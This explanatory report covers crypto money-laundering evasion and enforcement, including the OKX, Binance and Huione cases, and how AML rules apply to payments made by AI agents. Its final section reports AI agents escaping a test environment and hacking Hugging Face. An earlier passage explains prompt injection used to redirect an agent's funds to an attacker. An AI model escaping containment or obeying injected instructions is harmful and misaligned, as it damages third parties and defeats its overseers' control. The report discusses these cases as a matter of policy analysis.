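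According to reports in November 2026, the FATF will also review crypto hubs, with findings due in June 2027. Focusing on hubs makes sense because 69 countries and territories account for nearly the whole market. The review could also show whether supervisors there use their powers, which the yearly survey cannot establish as long as governments report on themselves.

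## How are the rules evaded, and what has enforcement achieved?

Most evasion takes one of four forms: serving customers from abroad without a licence, posing as an ordinary customer at a licensed firm, moving to a lenient country, or avoiding providers altogether. Regulators have responded by licensing foreign firms, getting their apps removed, cutting them off from banks and, in the United States, imposing penalties as large as Binance's $4.3 billion. Several big exchanges changed how they operate as a result. It is much less clear that money laundering fell. The Huione Group in Cambodia kept operating under new names for at least a year after authorities began shutting parts of it down.

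### Selling to customers without a licence

An offshore provider might be incorporated in the Seychelles, with its compliance staff somewhere else and its customers in India. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes how such firms find customers, for example through local influencers, sponsored events and video tutorials. Some tell customers to give false information or to use a VPN, which can hide the country they are connecting from. Others have just misunderstood which countries' laws apply to them.

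OKX, one of the world's largest exchanges, knowingly served Americans despite its official policy of blocking them. Until November 2022, customers could trade without completing an identity check. When OKX began to introduce checks, its staff told American customers how to get around the ban with false information. In February 2025, its Seychelles company pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transmitting business and agreed to pay over $504 million.

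Offshore groups can also make it hard to tell which company is responsible for a customer. When France's financial intelligence unit asked a French exchange about some customers, it was told that another branch of the group served them, in several cases from a country with weak rules or none. Spanish officials got a similar answer, but the "branch" turned out to be an independent data-processing company, which disputed a foreign agency's right to ask it for customer information.

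In a German drugs case, police traced about 800,000 euros in crypto to an offshore exchange. The exchange referred them to one European country for one account and to another country for a related account. The money had come from an account in the name of the suspect's mother, opened with a neighbouring country's identity documents but used only from German internet addresses. After a court ordered the seizure, getting the money took about four months. Some requests to offshore firms take up to a year, which is long enough to move tokens elsewhere.

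### Hiding inside a licensed firm

Offshore providers usually still need a way to turn tokens into ordinary money. In India, some take deposits through the national instant-payment system and pay customers out through locally registered exchanges. This can be legitimate if the local exchange knows it is dealing with an offshore provider, much as a small foreign bank holds an account at a bigger one. But the provider can also open an account as a private individual, and the exchange then sees one customer when the account may serve thousands.

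In Estonia, an unlicensed provider traded on an exchange through accounts that appeared to belong to private individuals. The accounts made large and small trades at very high frequency and with repetitive timing, which is not how individuals trade. Their e-mail addresses also contained the name of an automated trading platform. The exchange had treated them as ordinary retail users, and it later lost its licence.

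Binance, the largest exchange, had a similar problem on a bigger scale. It let trading firms open sub-accounts for their own clients and did little to check who those clients were. Suex and Garantex, two exchanges that came under US sanctions, operated through Binance. BestMixer, a mixing service, used several accounts to make thousands of transactions of 1.9 to 2 bitcoin, because Binance did not ask for identification for amounts up to 2 bitcoin.

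Such accounts are easy to overlook. Supervisors and analysis firms told the FATF that these accounts can carry far more criminal money than a typical customer's account while making up only a small share of the exchange's total trading.

### Moving to a lenient country, or to no provider

Firms can avoid strict supervision by incorporating in a country that has little of it. They can also buy a company that already has a licence, which may let them skip the checks on new applicants. Where the law requires a local compliance officer, some appoint a "dummy" who cannot see the customer records. India now interviews the officer before it registers a firm.

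Customers also move offshore to avoid rules. In 2022 India began to withhold 1% of the value of each crypto transfer as tax. A trader who sells her whole holding and buys back fifty times in a year would have about 40% of it withheld, even if she can credit that against her tax bill later. According to the FATF, analyses from regulated firms found that a significant share of trading then moved to unregistered offshore exchanges. Those firms lost business and want a lower tax, so they have a reason to stress the effect, but traders had an obvious incentive to leave.

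Nigeria had a similar experience between 2021 and 2023, when it in effect stopped banks from dealing with crypto firms. Regulated activity shrank and users moved to offshore platforms. Both measures show that customers leave supervised firms when using them becomes expensive or difficult, although neither was an ordinary anti-money-laundering rule.

Other people avoid providers by moving stablecoins between unhosted wallets. The FATF reports that Islamic State and al-Qaeda increasingly prefer stablecoins to Bitcoin. They change addresses often and split payments into tiny amounts, but they still use intermediaries, passing the payments through exchanges and brokers that do few customer checks.

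### The Huione Group

Huione began around 2014 as a currency exchange and grew into a financial conglomerate based in Phnom Penh. Huione Pay was a payment company with branches across Cambodia, and Huione Crypto ran an exchange. Huione Guarantee, later renamed Haowang Guarantee, was a marketplace on the messaging app Telegram. Its merchants sold money-laundering services and equipment for holding people captive in scam compounds, including electronic shackles. The marketplace also held buyers' payments in escrow. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that it had processed at least $49 billion in crypto since 2021, a figure that covers all turnover, not only criminal money.

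FinCEN (2025) found that the group received at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. The agency gave amounts for some of the sources, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts and about $300 million from online scams, but these amounts add up to less than a tenth of the total. It relied partly on non-public information, so outsiders cannot check the $4 billion figure.

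Registration achieves little if nobody then inspects the firm. Huione's companies, for example, were licensed or registered in three countries. Huione Pay held a licence from Cambodia's central bank, although the bank had banned payment firms from dealing in crypto since 2018. Huione Crypto was a registered company in Poland. It and two sister companies were also registered with FinCEN in the United States, two of them apparently using a mail-forwarding address in Denver.

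In July 2024 a stablecoin issuer froze over $29 million in a Huione wallet because of suspected links to fraud. Two months later Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin, USDH, and advertised it as "unfreezable" and beyond the reach of traditional regulators. The FATF attributes the launch directly to the freeze. The timing and the advertising support this, though Huione may have wanted its own coin anyway.

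But USDH, which supposedly nobody can freeze, doesn't seem to have replaced the coins that issuers can freeze. The analysis firm Global Ledger found that Huione's wallets were involved in more than $10 billion of transactions between 1 May and 17 June 2025 in Tether, the largest stablecoin, which its issuer can freeze. Some of this may be the same money moving several times. Even so, eight months after launching USDH, Huione still depended heavily on Tether, probably because scammers can spend or exchange it almost anywhere, whereas USDH is useful only to people who trust Huione.

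Huione responded to other pressure mostly by changing names, as FinCEN (2026) describes:

| Date | What happened to Huione | What Huione did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Analysis firms publicised its marketplace | Renamed the marketplace Haowang Guarantee in October |
| March 2025 | Cambodia revoked Huione Pay's licence | Moved the business to H-Pay, which had a licence by June |
| May 2025 | FinCEN proposed to cut it off from US banks, and Telegram reportedly banned the marketplace | Sent customers to Tudou Guarantee, another marketplace in which it had already bought a stake |
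| October 2025 | FinCEN made the ban final | Had put H-Pay signs on Huione Pay's headquarters by November |
| April 2026 | Cambodia reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence | FinCEN expects another successor |

The group could easily replace names and signs, and a new licence took only a few months, but customers' trust was harder to replace. By December 2025 H-Pay had suffered a bank run, and its headquarters door carried a note to depositors about a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". The US ban may not have set off the run, but the run is the clearest sign that the group suffered real damage.

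In June 2026 FinCEN proposed to extend its ban to H-Pay and to any "successor entity" that takes over Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. FinCEN would not need a new rule after each name change, but somebody would still have to recognise the successor. To estimate the cost to banks, the agency assumed a 50% chance of naming another successor in any year, because it had no data for a better guess.

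At the same time, the Justice Department seized a cloud computing account that hosted the group's systems, with help from Google and two analysis firms, Chainalysis and Elliptic. By then, governments had acted against Huione through banks, licences and a cloud host, and private companies had acted through Telegram and a stablecoin. Each measure hurt Huione most where it had no substitute ready, so it is reasonable to test any proposed control point for AI agents by whether a substitute is readily available.

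### Licensing and blocking offshore firms

Some countries require a licence from foreign firms that serve their residents, which the FATF calls an activity-based approach. In the 2026 survey, 39 of 114 countries required licences from both local and offshore providers, four only from offshore providers that met certain conditions, and 50 only from local firms. The remaining 21 gave other answers.

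A year earlier, 37 countries said they used the activity-based approach, so it has spread slowly. The figures are also uncertain. Only 95 countries in the 2026 survey reported a licensing law in force, so some of the 114 were presumably describing unfinished laws.

Countries that regulate foreign crypto exchanges have to define what counts as serving their residents. In Argentina, an exchange based abroad must register if it uses a web address ending in ".ar", advertises to residents, has arrangements to receive their money, or earns more than 20% of its worldwide turnover from them. EU law lets a foreign firm without EU authorisation serve customers who approach it entirely on their own initiative. A Seychelles exchange may therefore serve Marta, in Lisbon, if she finds it herself, but not if she finds it through a Portuguese influencer whom the exchange paid.

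Getting foreign firms to comply is harder than defining a virtual asset provider. New Zealand asked 20 offshore providers with customers there about their duties, and 12 disputed that its rules applied to them. When Britain's financial regulator surveyed 150 firms before new advertising rules took effect, only 24 replied.

Regulators therefore turned to businesses that offshore firms depend on. Japan asked Apple and Google to remove the apps of several unregistered exchanges in early 2025, and Britain has made over 60 such requests. India has had internet companies take down 85 web addresses. Britain also warned banks and payment firms that money earned from illegal crypto advertising could count as criminal property, exposing them to money-laundering charges. Nigerian banks can now serve licensed crypto firms but must refuse unlicensed ones, so customers have a legal alternative that they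 lacked under the earlier ban.

Blocking probably works best on casual customers, because determined ones can use a VPN. But an exchange needs many casual customers to make money. The regulators' figures cover requests and warnings, not how many people stopped using the firms, so they don't show how well blocking works.

Japan got a clearer result from Binance. After a warning, Binance bought a registered Japanese exchange, renamed it Binance Japan and moved its Japanese customers there, with new identity checks. By 30 November 2023 it had stopped offering trading on its global platform to residents of Japan, and customers who had not moved could only withdraw their money. Japan could offer Binance a legal way to keep a large market, but a country with few customers has much less to bargain with.

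Authorities in a firm's home country can do more, because the firm has a registration or an office there to lose. In a case begun in December 2023, regulators in the Cayman Islands and Abu Dhabi worked together on a crypto group with companies in both places and found that its owner had overridden its anti-money-laundering controls. The Cayman regulator cancelled the group's registration, while Abu Dhabi imposed $8.85 million in penalties and banned the owner.

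### Binance and the other American cases

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and failing to register as a money transmitter. It agreed to pay over $4.3 billion, and its settlement with the Treasury was the largest in the department's history. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. KuCoin, another exchange that had served Americans without registering, pleaded guilty in January 2025 and agreed to pay nearly $300 million. OKX pleaded guilty a month later.

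Binance stayed in business after the penalty but has come under new US scrutiny. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said in October that the Justice Department was examining whether Binance had kept to the 2023 settlement and whether it had broken sanctions on Iran. In September, prosecutors in Manhattan had asked to confiscate $61 million that they say came from black-market Iranian oil and passed through Binance. Prosecutors have not accused the company or its staff of wrongdoing, and the inquiry may end without charges. Binance said it was strengthening its controls and would cooperate.

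Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance* reports that a group of Democratic senators has asked the Treasury and Justice Departments for updates on their oversight of Binance. In December, International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) reported that company records show Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed the executive, José David Roa Santana, and referred its findings to the Justice Department. The company was therefore slow to act on what it had found.

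Meanwhile, North Korean hackers robbed Binance in October 2026, and the government is helping it recover over $6 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). In November the department filed an action to confiscate $1.1 billion of that. Marquez's *Binance Hack* (2026) reports that this part is frozen USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and that court filings show why recovering it will be complicated.

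The $1.1 billion is nearly forty times what the issuer froze at Huione in 2024, so freezing can work on a large scale. But that sum is less than a fifth of what the hackers took.

### Has enforcement reduced money laundering?

Chainalysis estimated that criminal and sanctioned addresses received at least $154 billion in crypto in 2025, far more than a year earlier but less than 1% of the crypto transactions it tracks. Most of the increase came from sanctioned organisations, so the total can rise because governments sanction more people, even if nobody launders more money.

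The estimates also change a lot. Chainalysis first put the figure for 2023 at $24.2 billion, then raised it to $46.1 billion a year later after identifying more criminal addresses. A fall in the latest year may therefore only mean that analysts have not yet found all the addresses. The estimates leave out most drug money that dealers collect in cash and then convert into crypto, because nothing on the ledger marks it as criminal.

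Even with better data on volume, analysts could not separate deterrence from displacement. Suppose criminals send $100 million a year through an exchange, and after a large fine the figure drops to $20 million. Analysts find $50 million of the missing $80 million at an offshore exchange. Criminals may have stopped laundering the other $30 million, or they may have moved it to wallets that the analysts don't recognise. The exchange could point to an 80% drop, although the fine deterred at most 30% of the laundering.

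Much of the evidence comes from single cases, and those mostly point to displacement. Indian traders moved offshore, and Huione moved to H-Pay. After American and European police took down Garantex in March 2025, its customers could go to Grinex, an exchange that the US Treasury says Garantex's employees set up to evade sanctions. But case studies rarely cover successful deterrence, because it leaves nothing for the police to find. TRM Labs, another analysis firm, told the FATF that offshore providers may have much more contact with criminal money than local ones. That is consistent with displacement, but criminals could also have been using offshore exchanges from the start because their controls were lax.

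Critics ask whether the system is worth its cost. The policy researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering compliance across all of finance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. Recoveries in crypto also look small next to the losses. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force* page lists about $1.08 billion in crypto restrained by the unit. In 2025 alone, victims told the FBI they had lost $7.2 billion to crypto investment fraud, and many victims never report. Restraint only freezes the money until a court decides who gets it.

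Defenders of the rules reply that confiscation is the wrong measure. If an exchange turns a criminal away, there is no money to confiscate, and prosecutors can use a good record to convict someone without recovering any money. Reports have been useful in two cases that might add nothing to confiscation totals. In Canada, suspicious transaction reports helped convict a person who had raised funds for a terrorist group. In India, registered exchanges noticed unusual deposits from offshore wallets, and their reports led the financial intelligence unit to an underground channel for money from scam compounds.

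The defenders are right about confiscation, but they can use "prevention" to excuse almost any result unless somebody measures it. One possible measure is the price of laundering, since launderers should charge more if the controls increase their risk. Haowang Guarantee's merchants offered their services in Telegram channels, so researchers could have compared their fees before and after the 2024 freeze. If the fees hardly changed, the freeze probably did little to make laundering harder.

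## Do the existing rules cover AI agents that make payments?

Existing rules cover an agent's payments whenever a bank, an exchange or the agent provider controls the money. If only the user holds the keys to the agent's wallet, probably no firm has to check who that user is. Agents can pay in amounts far below the usual thresholds, although the rules handle this better than one might expect. In 2026, British authorities began considering what needs changing, mostly in the rules on consent and liability.

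### How agents pay

An agent can pay with its owner's card or bank account, or from a crypto wallet. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on research Visa commissioned, says the choice depends on the size of the purchase. When an agent books a flight for someone, the payment looks like any other online purchase, and cards suit it well. But a fixed card fee would cost far more than a one-cent web search that an agent buys from another program.

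Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, lists four emerging protocols, or shared technical standards:

| Protocol | Main backers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) | Google | Records in signed "mandates" what the user told the agent to buy and then approved |
| ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol) | OpenAI and Stripe | Connects AI assistants to shops, so that a user can buy something during a chat |
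| MPP (Machine Payments Protocol) | Stripe and Tempo | Lets software pay for online services, one at a time or in sessions with a spending limit |
| x402 | Coinbase | Makes a crypto payment part of an ordinary web request |

Suppose Marta runs a price-comparison site, and her agent buys price look-ups from a data seller through x402:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for a price.
2. The server answers with code 402, which the web's engineers set aside in 1997 for "Payment Required", and asks for 2 cents.
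3. The agent signs an authorisation for 2 cents and sends its request again.
4. A facilitator, a service that relays payments, checks the signature, posts the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the price.

Marta doesn't approve the individual purchases. x402 doesn't require an AI model, and a simple script that buys the same look-ups leaves the same record on the blockchain.

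### How much agents spend

The largest numbers come from the protocol itself. Vaughn (2026), in *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, quotes x402's own figures of about 75 million payments and $24 million in 30 days, and attributes roughly half the activity to wash trading, in which people in effect pay themselves. Outside analysts have made their own counts:

| Count | Payments | Value | Average payment |
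|---|---|---|---|
| x402's own figures, 30 days | 75.4 million | $24 million | 32 cents |
| Visa, x402, May 2025 to April 2026, without known wash trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Hodge, x402, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa, MPP, first few weeks | 115,000 | $25,000 | 22 cents |

Most payments are tiny, so the averages make a typical payment look bigger than it is. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a Chainalysis count of over 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, of which more than 87% were for less than 10 cents. But payments above one dollar made up about 95% of the value by early 2026, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

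AI agents probably account for little of this money. Hodge removed payments that people made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A strict test for agent-like behaviour attributed 0.6% of that to agents and a loose test 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months. The strict test may miss agents that repeatedly pay a single seller, because they look like scripts.

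The trend is also disputed. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that x402's volume fell 93% in 2026, while Chainalysis shows steep growth. They differ partly because Chainalysis gives a running total, which cannot fall. Even on a generous count, the sums are small. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites an estimate of $73 million in agent payments over a year, about $5 for every $1 million that Visa processes.

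The amounts could still grow quickly, since Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google are among the 40 members of the foundation that now looks after x402. For now, agents that pay by themselves are a small money-laundering risk compared with the exchanges and offshore providers that regulators already struggle to supervise.

### Who has duties under three designs

The FATF's definition of a VASP depends on what a firm does for its customers, while the American test depends on who controls the money. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, apply the American test to agents. What matters, these lawyers argue, is whether the platform keeps real authority over the payments, and how autonomous the software is matters much less. These tests give different answers for three common designs:

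| | Agent uses the user's account at a bank or exchange | Agent provider holds the wallet's keys | Only the user, or secure hardware, holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the funds? | The bank or exchange, on the user's instructions | The agent provider | The user |
| Is anyone a VASP? | The exchange, if the account holds crypto. The agent provider possibly, if it routes crypto orders | The agent provider | Probably nobody |
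| Is anyone a US money transmitter? | Usually the exchange, but probably not the agent provider | The agent provider | Probably nobody |
| Who must identify the customer? | The bank or exchange | The agent provider | Nobody at the wallet, only an exchange where the user buys or sells tokens |
| Who must report suspicion? | The bank or exchange | The agent provider | Nobody at the wallet, only exchanges at either end |

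**The user's own account.** When Daniel's travel assistant pays from his bank account, the bank has already identified him and watches the account. The travel company may need a licence too. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June 2026 meeting hosted by Vanderbilt Law School and the Fintech Foundation. Participants pointed out that choosing a hotel is not a regulated activity in Britain, but instructing a bank to pay for it is. Rules on "payment initiation" already cover firms that send such instructions without holding the money, so an agent's operator would need a licence or a licensed partner. It is less clear whether the operator needs one if the assistant only types in a card number.

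Banks have difficulty recognising suspicious payments by AI agents because they tune their fraud checks to human habits. A hundred rapid purchases at three in the morning look like theft, but they may be normal for an agent. A bank that gets too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. The roundtable participants knew of no satisfactory solution.

**Keys with the agent provider.** If Daniel instead puts 200 dollars in stablecoins into a wallet whose keys the travel company holds, the company is a VASP, like an exchange. It has to identify him, watch his payments and report suspicious ones. In the United States it would need to register with FinCEN and usually get a licence in every state where it operates.

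A company could rent wallets from a licensed custodian to avoid this. The custodian would then have the duties of a VASP, but it might see the travel company as a single customer and not see the thousands of users like Daniel behind it. The Estonian exchange that mistook an unlicensed provider's accounts for those of ordinary retail users had much the same problem.

Partial control is harder to judge. Klungness and colleagues expect closer scrutiny of a platform that shares the keys, pools users' money, or can pause or redirect payments, even if it does so to prevent fraud. FinCEN's 2019 guidance was more lenient toward a company that holds only one of three keys and cannot make payments on its own.

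This could discourage useful safety features. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that an agent will read, for example to send its money to the attacker. The roundtable participants worried that a single attack could work on thousands of agents at once. A provider with a pause button could stop the payments, but having one also makes the provider look more like a money transmitter. Crypto developers have the same reason to destroy their emergency keys.

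If Marta runs the agent on her own computer and keeps the keys there, she is spending her own money, as Rui does from his unhosted wallet. Her software supplier, like the maker of a hardware wallet, is probably not a VASP.

This design is less common than the marketing might lead people to think, because an agent that pays while Marta sleeps has to be able to sign payments without her. If the agent runs on the provider's servers with access to the key, the provider can in practice move her money, even if she has a copy of the key. A secure chip can prevent this by holding the key and signing only payments that fit rules Marta has set. But if the provider can change those rules remotely, it has much the same power as the founders of a supposedly decentralised exchange who hold the administrator keys.

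A provider that doesn't hold the keys could also be a VASP under the FATF's concept of "active facilitation". If its servers choose the seller, prepare each crypto payment and take a fee, it resembles a website that routes orders to a decentralised exchange. The FATF would judge each case individually, and an agent provider could argue that Marta's agent is only buying data.

When nobody controls the wallet, regulators may look to the other firms that take part in these payments. One is the facilitator, which relays the payment but cannot change the amount or the payee that Marta's agent has signed. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found that 20 wallets relayed nine in ten payments of this type on Base in August. One wallet had funded all 20, but Bitquery could not identify its owner. Although a single operator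 seems to relay most of the traffic, regulating it might not give lasting control over the payments, because anyone can become a facilitator and sellers could switch to another.

The stablecoin issuer is harder to replace. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value on x402 moved in USDC, whose issuer can freeze tokens. Freezing helps only after someone has identified a criminal address, so customer checks are still needed.

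### 50,000 payments of 2 cents

Marta's agent makes 50,000 look-ups a day at 2 cents each, so she spends $1,000 a day, or $30,000 a month. Each payment is far below the FATF's threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros and the American threshold of $3,000.

Something similar already happens. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, averaging about 0.7 cents each, or about 254,000 payments and $1,800 a day. The receiving address had spent almost nothing. It may belong to an innocent metered service, and nobody can tell from the ledger whether an AI model made the purchases.

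Existing rules cover more of these payments than their small size suggests. The threshold for identity checks matters for one-off customers, but if Marta opens a wallet at a provider that holds its keys, she is a continuing customer, and the provider has to identify her even if she never spends more than a cent at a time. For one-off customers, the FATF's threshold also covers several operations that appear to be linked, as 50,000 payments a day from one wallet to one seller surely would. Providers must also report suspicious activity even when each payment is small, since a pattern of payments can be suspicious.

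US law also forbids structuring, which means splitting up payments on purpose to stay below a reporting threshold. Marta isn't doing that, since each look-up simply costs 2 cents, but a launderer who tells an agent to keep every payment small may well be. A 2026 survey by Mao and colleagues of the security of agents that trade and pay includes structuring among 12 ways to attack or misuse them. They regard it as one of the slower threats, and often one of the harder ones to detect, because the harm builds up over time. If the agent chose the small amounts itself, it would also be harder to prove that a person meant to evade the rules.

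The rules on linked payments leave several matters open:

- **Which payments belong together.** Marta's agent could pay 50,000 different sellers, or spend $1 a day from each of 1,000 wallets. A provider that hosts all the wallets can add up her payments, but nobody has that view if she spreads them over several providers or uses unhosted wallets. Software can create millions of wallets in seconds.
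- **Over what period.** The FATF's phrase about operations that "appear to be linked" does not say whether to add up a day, a month or a year.
- **What counts as one payment.** In an MPP session, the agent sets money aside and then spends it through signed vouchers that never appear separately on the blockchain. Marta's 50,000 look-ups might then appear as one transfer of $1,000. Some x402 sellers also combine purchases. The technical design could therefore decide whether a threshold applies to exactly the same shopping.

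The EU has the opposite problem, since its travel rule has no threshold. If both Marta and the seller used crypto firms in the EU, her firm would have to send full identifying data with each 2-cent payment, 50,000 times a day. If the payments were combined into one daily settlement, her firm would send the data only once. Companies therefore have a good reason to combine small payments, which would also make the payments easier to supervise.

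Tiny payments are currently a poor way to launder a large sum. Moving $1 million at Marta's pace would take 1,000 days. A hundred agents could do it in ten days, but they would make 5 million payments a day, more than eight times the daily number Bitquery counted in August on the five blockchains it compared. Investigators would almost certainly notice that many payments. Smaller sums are a more realistic concern, especially for terrorist financing, where a few thousand dollars can matter.

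Monitoring therefore has to change. Hodge notes that agents' payments are small enough to fall below nearly every limit on value but numerous enough to exceed nearly every limit on number, so a system built for people either misses them or raises constant alarms. Mao and colleagues want providers to track total exposure over days or weeks, though they consider such monitoring immature.

Exchanges could start with deposits, which are larger and fewer than payments. According to Chainalysis, about 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days. Marta probably tops up her agent's wallet from an exchange that has verified her identity, and the seller will eventually want to convert the payment into ordinary money. But the exchange has to act quickly. In the same data, the median new wallet in late 2025 waited 73 days after receiving money before it paid for anything.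 By the third quarter of 2026 the median wait was only 18 minutes.

### What regulators said in 2026

Britain has been the most active. In February, the government announced in HM Treasury's *Payments Forward Plan* that it would consider whether payments made by AI agents need new regulation. In March, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, listed the subject among its priorities for payment firms. Payment Expert (2026) described this as the first time the FCA had included the subject in such a document.

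The UK Treasury then opened a consultation in July. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Treasury conceded that present payment rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI". One difficulty is that the rules on customer authentication assume a person is there to confirm a payment, so they do not fit well when an agent makes several purchases for a customer.

The consultation closed on 6 October. A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026) explains that the Treasury would move technical requirements into the FCA's own rules but keep the provisions that determine which firms need regulating in legislation. If so, the FCA could adapt authentication for agents fairly quickly, but bringing agent providers under regulation for the first time would take longer. The Mills Review, which made recommendations on AI to the FCA, is expected to lead to a review of which firms need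 regulating.

These British questions are mostly about making agents' payments work and protecting customers when payments go wrong, and much less about money laundering. Klungness and colleagues consider it unclear how US federal and state authorities will apply the licensing rules to agents.

Courts have decided little so far. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. If Daniel gives the assistant access to his account and it books the wrong hotel, it is unclear whether the payment counts as authorised. The rule also generally does not cover crypto payments. AP2's signed mandates would at least show what he asked for, but no court has tested them. The roundtable participants discussed an agent that pays £202 when the user set a limit of £200. They expected lawsuits soon, including over agents that run up large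 bills while doing exactly what the user wanted.

### Who should answer for an agent's payments?

Some lawyers see an agent as a tool and would hold its operator responsible. Existing law supports this view, because an AI agent cannot own assets, sign contracts or be liable in its own name. Several participants at the roundtable thought the concern about agents' identity was misplaced, since courts and regulators had already dealt with automated trading. Treating the agent as a tool works well when a shop runs one on its own website. It helps less with Daniel's assistant, where the operator could be Daniel, the travel company or the firm that supplies the assistant.

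Responsibility can also depend on intent. *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto* (Fodouop and Ndiaye, 2025) describes a hypothetical team that trains an agent on news about frauds and tells it to maximise profits. If the agent then defrauds investors, the team could argue that it never intended fraud and that software has no intentions. The team would still look reckless, but wire fraud, the main US charge in such cases, requires intent.

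Mao and colleagues would treat the company that runs the infrastructure for agents' wallets as the VASP. Whoever deploys an agent would have to prove their identity first, and the company would monitor payments and file reports. This is a sensible division of work, and it is already close to existing law where the company holds the keys. But Mao and colleagues also read the FATF's definition as covering such operators generally. If users hold their own keys, the company may not be transferring or safeguarding anything, and governments would have to extend the definition to cover it.

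Fodouop and Ndiaye argued in January 2025 for new but light rules. Every agent that can trade or spend would have to be linked to a responsible person or organisation, which regulators could look up during an investigation. Platforms would be shielded from liability if they made sure their agents were registered, and otherwise might have to pay for the harm those agents caused. Users of decentralised services could register under anonymised identifiers, without a full identity check.

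The proposal would reach some agents whose users hold the keys, if a platform helped create them. It would also cost far less than licensing. But voluntary registries of agents already exist on blockchains, and Hodge found that most participants don't use them to declare who owns an agent. Platforms that faced liability would probably declare owners more often. The case for urgency has weakened. Fodouop and Ndiaye cited a forecast of over a million crypto agents by the end of 2025, but Hodge found that agents moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month on x402 in 2026.

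Others would rely on existing law until serious harm appears. *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*, a blog post by the payment company GoCardless, reports that the Mills Review found that the British framework is sound and that the gap is in practical tools for proving whom an agent acts for. On money laundering, roundtable participants observed that regulators have often managed with rules that had known gaps.

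The sums are small, so regulators have some reason to wait, but the history of crypto suggests they shouldn't wait long. The FATF took more than five years to turn the American approach of 2013 into a global standard. Some participants also feared that banks would bear most of the cost if regulators can only act against financial firms, as has happened with crypto.

A new licence for all agents that make payments therefore seems premature. But regulators could now settle whether an agent provider that can pause a payment but not redirect it is responsible for the money, and how providers should add up very small payments. Both questions probably need only guidance, which is how FinCEN dealt with bitcoin exchangers in 2013. Providers could then build their systems around the answers.

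## Who would have to register as the provider of an AI agent?

Neither the United States nor the European Union makes a firm register just because it runs AI agents for other people. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would create such a register, mainly to give agents access to large online platforms. The EU's AI Act already applies to agents, but its duties depend mostly on what an AI system is for. If lawmakers wanted a general register, the FATF's way of defining a VASP would be a reasonable starting point, though it would miss firms that cause harm with agents they run for themselves.

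### A definition by activity

The FATF lists activities and puts duties on anyone who performs one of them for others as a business. Lawmakers could instead define agent providers by their technology, but then they would have to decide how much autonomy makes a program an agent. They could also set a threshold for the computing power used to train the model, but a two-person start-up can rent a powerful model and build an agent on it. A list of activities can cover both the start-up and the company it rents from, whatever they call their products.

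For agents, the list might cover anyone who, as a business, uses an AI system to do one or more of these things for or on behalf of others:

1. sending messages, publishing content or filing documents with third parties
2. making, changing or cancelling agreements with third parties
3. changing accounts, records or computer systems that third parties run
4. holding passwords or other credentials that let an agent do any of these things

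The fourth item serves the same purpose as private keys in the VASP definition. The list doesn't include searching or summarising, so it would not cover a research assistant. Banks and VASPs would keep their present duties for payments. Lawmakers can't leave AI out of the definition completely, because it would then cover ordinary newsletter services, which also send messages for their customers.

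The definition also has to specify who performs the activity. The best candidate is whoever can start and stop the agent and change its instructions or permissions. That leaves out a developer who only sells access to a model and a cloud company that only rents out computers.

### Three cases

Daniel's travel assistant writes to hotels, makes bookings and holds his passwords, so it is clearly covered. But its provider could be either the travel company, which offers it to Daniel, or the supplier, which runs the software. If only the supplier registers, it may not know who the users are, just as a custodian that rents wallets to the travel company may not know who uses them. It would be sensible for the travel company to identify Daniel, who has an account there, and for the supplier to keep the logs. The law would still need to make one of them answerable if that arrangement fails.

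An insurer might use an agent to fix bugs in its own software. If the insurer runs the agent itself, it has no customer, so it is not a provider, just as a company that moves its own tokens is not a VASP. If the insurer rents the agent from another firm that runs it, that firm would be a provider only if the agent also acts on outsiders, for example by publishing code in a public library.

The exclusion makes sense for the insurer, but it would also have left out one of the most serious agent incidents of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. OpenAI was running those agents for itself, not for a customer. Money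 launderers usually need somebody else's services, so rules for businesses that serve others cover much of the laundering. An agent can do as much damage when its operator runs it only for itself, and safety rules for developers address that risk better than a register of providers.

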